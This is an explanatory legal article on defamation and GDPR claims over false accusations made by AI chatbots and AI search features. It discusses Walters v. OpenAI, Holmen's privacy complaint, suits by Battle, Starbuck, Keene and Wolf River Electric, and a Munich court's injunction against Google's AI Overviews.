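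Goldman reads this as implying that a company's efforts against hallucination always rule out actual malice. That would go too far, because a company could work hard to reduce errors in general while ignoring repeated complaints about one man. Musser and colleagues compared such a case to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld a finding of malice against a newspaper whose staff had declined to listen to tapes that could have undermined their story.

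The clinic cited Belanger's October 2023 Ars Technica feature to show that a company can act on a complaint. She had reported that OpenAI filtered false statements about an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, out of ChatGPT after he complained that they defamed him. If OpenAI could do that, refusing to do the same for the next person would be good evidence of recklessness. Walters could not use this argument because he did not tell OpenAI about ChatGPT's accusation against him before he sued, and he did not know of any time ChatGPT had repeated it.

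### A claim without damages

At Walters's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him to confirm that he was not claiming to have been harmed. "That is correct," he answered. He had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case brought him, and he agreed under oath that it had probably raised interest in his radio shows.

Walters asked instead for the presumed damages that libel per se can carry. The First Amendment requires proof of actual malice for presumed damages when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, even if the plaintiff is a private person. Walters argued that an invented story with one reader was a private matter, citing *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a false report sent to five subscribers. Cason held that the accusation concerned a public matter. She added that presumed damages were irrelevant because Walters had admitted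 he suffered no harm.

Another reason Walters could not recover punitive damages was that he had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction before suing, as Georgia requires of libel plaintiffs who seek them. He said a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement from a finished chat. That is reasonable as far as Riehl is concerned, but a request would also have alerted OpenAI to the false statement, making any later repetition much stronger evidence of malice.

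### If the reader had been an employer

Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of the firms that represented OpenAI, called the judgment "precedent-setting". It was the first of its kind, but as a trial court's order it does not bind other courts, including other trial judges in Georgia. Browning thinks its value as a guide is limited because the outcome depended so much on the parties, the judge and Georgia law. Several of the grounds would not apply in a case with a different plaintiff and a different reader.

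Suppose a hiring manager asks a chatbot about a bookkeeper with no public profile. It answers that she stole from her last employer, and the manager believes it and withdraws a job offer. Her lost wages are actual damages, which she can seek without having asked for a retraction. Because she is not a public figure, she only has to prove negligence, not actual malice. She may even be able to claim presumed damages, because an accusation about an unknown bookkeeper is closer to the private report in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

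The argument about meaning would also change. The manager believed the accusation, so the rule about disbelieving recipients would not apply. He had no court document to compare with the answer and no personal knowledge of the bookkeeper, and the company could not rely on a training cutoff for a chatbot that searches the web. The company would have only its general warnings and would argue that a reasonable manager checks before acting. A court would have to decide the question that Volokh raised. The bookkeeper should win that argument, though the company could cite Cason's remark about verification.

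She might also have to argue publication from the beginning. By the end of the Walters case, OpenAI had reduced its publication defense to a footnote and told Cason she did not need to decide it. Neither Goldman nor Browning reports a ruling on it.

Negligence would be the bookkeeper's hardest problem, because Cason's reasoning on it had little to do with who Walters or Riehl was. She would still have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and proving that the company knew its model made mistakes would not be enough. She would need to pay for an expert and obtain the company's engineering records. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side, while the opposing brief listed only John Monroe.

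## How other false accusations have fared

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer placed the boys' bodies in a pond near their home in Trondheim. Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons. According to noyb's complaint on his behalf, the age gap in the story was "eerily similar" to the real one.

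### Why Holmen relied on privacy law

Noyb, an Austrian nonprofit that brings privacy cases, filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. The complaint is a request for regulatory action, not a lawsuit, although the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) calls it a lawsuit. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

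A defamation claim would have been difficult because ChatGPT had shown the story only to Holmen. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI*, quotes JD Harriman, a California lawyer, who said that if Holmen forwarded the story he would become its publisher and "would have to sue himself". Harriman also expected harm to be hard to prove. Both are strong objections under American law, though Norwegian law may differ. His suggestion that an AI may be incapable of negligence is less convincing, since a plaintiff would accuse OpenAI, not the software.

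Under the GDPR's accuracy rule, Holmen does not have to show that anyone else read the story or that he lost money. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the GDPR covers data inside a company's systems as much as data it shares. OpenAI can still dispute which steps were reasonable. The warning in its terms of use helped it defeat Walters's lawsuit but may hurt it here, because noyb treats the same words as an admission that OpenAI cannot meet the accuracy rule.

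Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine, but did not ask for compensation. Deletion may be difficult because, although OpenAI could erase the saved conversation, the model may never have stored the murder story and may have composed it in reply to the question. Noyb says Holmen could be certain the output was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. When noyb complained in 2024 about a public figure's wrong birth date, OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

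OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that Holmen's complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with web search. Noyb agrees that ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer. That leaves a past error and a disagreement about what the model still contains, so a regulator has little reason to hurry.

The case has moved slowly. In much of its complaint, noyb argues that OpenAI's Dublin office has no real control over ChatGPT, so Norway should decide the matter. By June 30, 2025, however, the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the rule sending cases to Ireland may also have delayed older investigations into ChatGPT's launch.

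### Claims that ended without a ruling

ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had reported bribes by agents of Securency, a banknote printer then owned by Australia's central bank. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first formal step in an Australian defamation claim, but he never sued. Browning reports that a newer version of ChatGPT described Hood correctly. Hood also mentioned the cost of fighting a large company and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the false statements.

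Belanger is known to have covered two disputes in this group, Hood's complaint and the Munich ruling against Google. Browning credits the new version with the correction, while Belanger credited a filter. Both accounts may be true, but the difference matters to later plaintiffs because a better model might have stopped the accusation by accident.

Jeffery Battle's case could have tested what a company must do after a complaint. Battle, an Air Force veteran who teaches aviation, sued Microsoft in July 2023 over a summary in Bing search. It described his real career, then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Another man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had received that prison term after trying to join the Taliban. According to the complaint, as Browning summarizes it, the aviation teacher used Microsoft's reporting form, received a case number and exchanged emails with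 the Bing team. The false passage sometimes disappeared, then reappeared elsewhere. After Microsoft missed a deadline in a lawyer's letter, Battle sued for $25 million, representing himself.

Microsoft responded that Battle had a Microsoft account, and that its terms required him to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby agreed in October 2024 and put the lawsuit on hold. A year later, the court's docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age*. Even if Battle wins, the arbitrator's decision will not bind any court. Microsoft could use this defense because Battle was a customer, and it would be much harder to send someone to arbitration who had never accepted its terms.

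### What changes after a complaint

Lambert says the Walters judgment left open, among other questions, how notifying the company would affect a case, since Walters had not complained before he sued. A complaint can help a public figure show that the company recklessly let an accusation continue. It also lets a private plaintiff point to a specific failure instead of the general fact that models make mistakes.

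A complaint to the company does not prove fault by itself. The plaintiff still has to show that the complaint covered the statement in question and reached people who could act on it. He may also have to show that the company had a workable way to stop the statement, since a model can produce the same accusation in many different words.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has sued two companies over chatbot output. In April 2025 he sued Meta in Delaware over output that described him as a participant in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. He says he was in Tennessee that day. Fortune reports that he discovered the accusation in August 2024, when a motorcycle dealership unhappy with him posted a screenshot of it. He and Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta was at fault.

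Starbuck sued Google in the same court in October 2025. Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026, without finding that his allegations were true (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters he sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His suit is about 22 later statements, dated from August 14 to October 17, including false accusations of rape and a false account of him shooting a man in the leg.

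A Google spokesperson said that most of the claims related to Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That is hard to reconcile with the dates of the 22 statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the Bard output as something Google might have to pay for, but Adams's opinion treats it only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

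Google argued that Starbuck had to connect actual malice to the people responsible for the output, and that he had not revealed what his letters said. Adams had not seen the letters either, but Delaware courts consider at this stage only whether a plaintiff could possibly win. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer call the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached people who could have acted but did nothing. Starbuck can now look for evidence of that.

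The variety of the accusations may be a problem for Starbuck, because a letter about an invented assault would not warn Google that its model would later invent a shooting. The January 6 accusation is more promising for him because it appears four times among the 22 statements and he had already sued Meta over the same falsehood. If his letters to Google mentioned it, Google would have to explain why its software kept repeating the claim.

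He may also struggle to prove publication. Part of his case rests on the chatbot's statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. It also told him that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. Adams would not rule out either claim without evidence, but the chatbot probably hallucinated both, as it did a criminal record for him.

Without that figure, Starbuck would have to rely on his children and colleagues, who he says saw the statements, and on two unnamed people who asked him about accusations they had read. Seventeen of the 22 statements date from August 14 to 27, just after his second letter, so his side may have been testing the software. If so, he will need to find other users who received the same accusations.

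Google also cited the Walters judgment to argue that its warnings defeated the claim. Adams replied that Judge Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including evidence of what Riehl had seen. Delaware, unlike Georgia, does not require proof that the reader believed the accusation. She did not yet decide what effect Google's warnings had. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion and assumed for the time being that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams had no reason to decide either issue.

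*Keene v. Google* may give a clearer answer about notice because one of the accusations reappeared. James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued over Google's AI Overviews in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations. In May 2025 an Overview said he was serving a life sentence without parole, and a later one said the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says he complained at least three times and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error".

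In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, which means Keene must prove actual malice. Google had argued, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026), that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact. Durkin found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, a question he could not resolve on a motion to dismiss.

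In his amended complaint of October 14, Keene alleges that on June 15, 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove both the apology and the repetition, he will have much better evidence of malice than Walters did. Google could still argue that it tried and failed to fix the error, which would make recklessness harder to prove.

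Some of his newer objections are less serious. For example, he denies having been a drug "kingpin" and disputes a reference to weapons in a description of a 1996 sentence. These are details, and a falsely reported life sentence for murder is a much stronger basis for a claim. The amount he wants is unclear, since the complaint gives $2.5 million in one place and what looks like $250 million in another. As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

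### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, says it suffered the kind of harm that Walters admitted he had not. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they canceled because Google searches had led them to believe Wolf River had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. Minnesota's attorney general had sued other solar companies but never Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, and a letter served with its complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

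No court has tested that figure, but testimony from the customers would remove several of the problems Walters had. They were outside readers who, according to Wolf River, believed the accusation and acted on it. The company would still have to show that the false statement caused the cancellations, and a few witnesses are unlikely to account for $24.7 million. Wolf River must also prove fault. If a court treats the company as a private plaintiff, negligence will be enough, but proving it will require the kind of expert evidence Walters never offered.

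So far, the two sides have argued about which court should hear the case. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to answer. Google later moved the case to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that it had done so too late, The Volokh Conspiracy reports. He did not decide whether Google had defamed the company.

### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than the American judges in these cases. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a preliminary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in the same media group, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). Belanger (2026) covered the ruling on June 10 in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* and credited The Decoder, an AI news site, with drawing attention to it.

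Germany's highest civil court had treated ordinary search engines as indirect infringers because they only help people find what others have written. An indirect infringer generally becomes liable only after learning of a clear violation. The Munich court instead classified Google as a direct infringer, holding that AI Overviews make "independent, new, and substantive statements" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). One Overview had described a publisher as "known" for shady practices, then offered readers warnings and tips. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but under the court's reasoning Google was responsible for the Overviews' statements even without one.

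Google argued that users know AI can be unreliable and can check the linked sources. The court answered that the Overviews made complete statements of their own, with no sign that they might be unreliable. Checking would also have been difficult, because a reader who opened every link and did not find the accusation still could not have known whether it came from somewhere else. The court also pointed out that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the claim.

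The German court gave free speech little weight. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes the court describing an AI's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction. American courts may be slower to accept this reasoning, because the First Amendment can also protect the public's interest in receiving information.

The injunction stops Google from repeating particular claims but does not award damages. Google must pay 80 percent of the legal costs, which suggests the publishers did not win on every point. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) dates the ruling to June 12, but that was the day Google announced its appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*, 2026). Google told Ars Technica that the decision was "not yet final" and said elsewhere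 that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors. The company repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify" in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Google is right that the order covers only certain claims about two companies, but the reasoning would apply to any Overview that makes an accusation that isn't in its sources. Belanger wrote that the ruling could affect all AI search engines and chatbots that paraphrase their sources badly. Moody thinks Google could remove AI Overviews from Germany if it loses the appeal. A chatbot company would have a harder choice because generated answers are its whole product.
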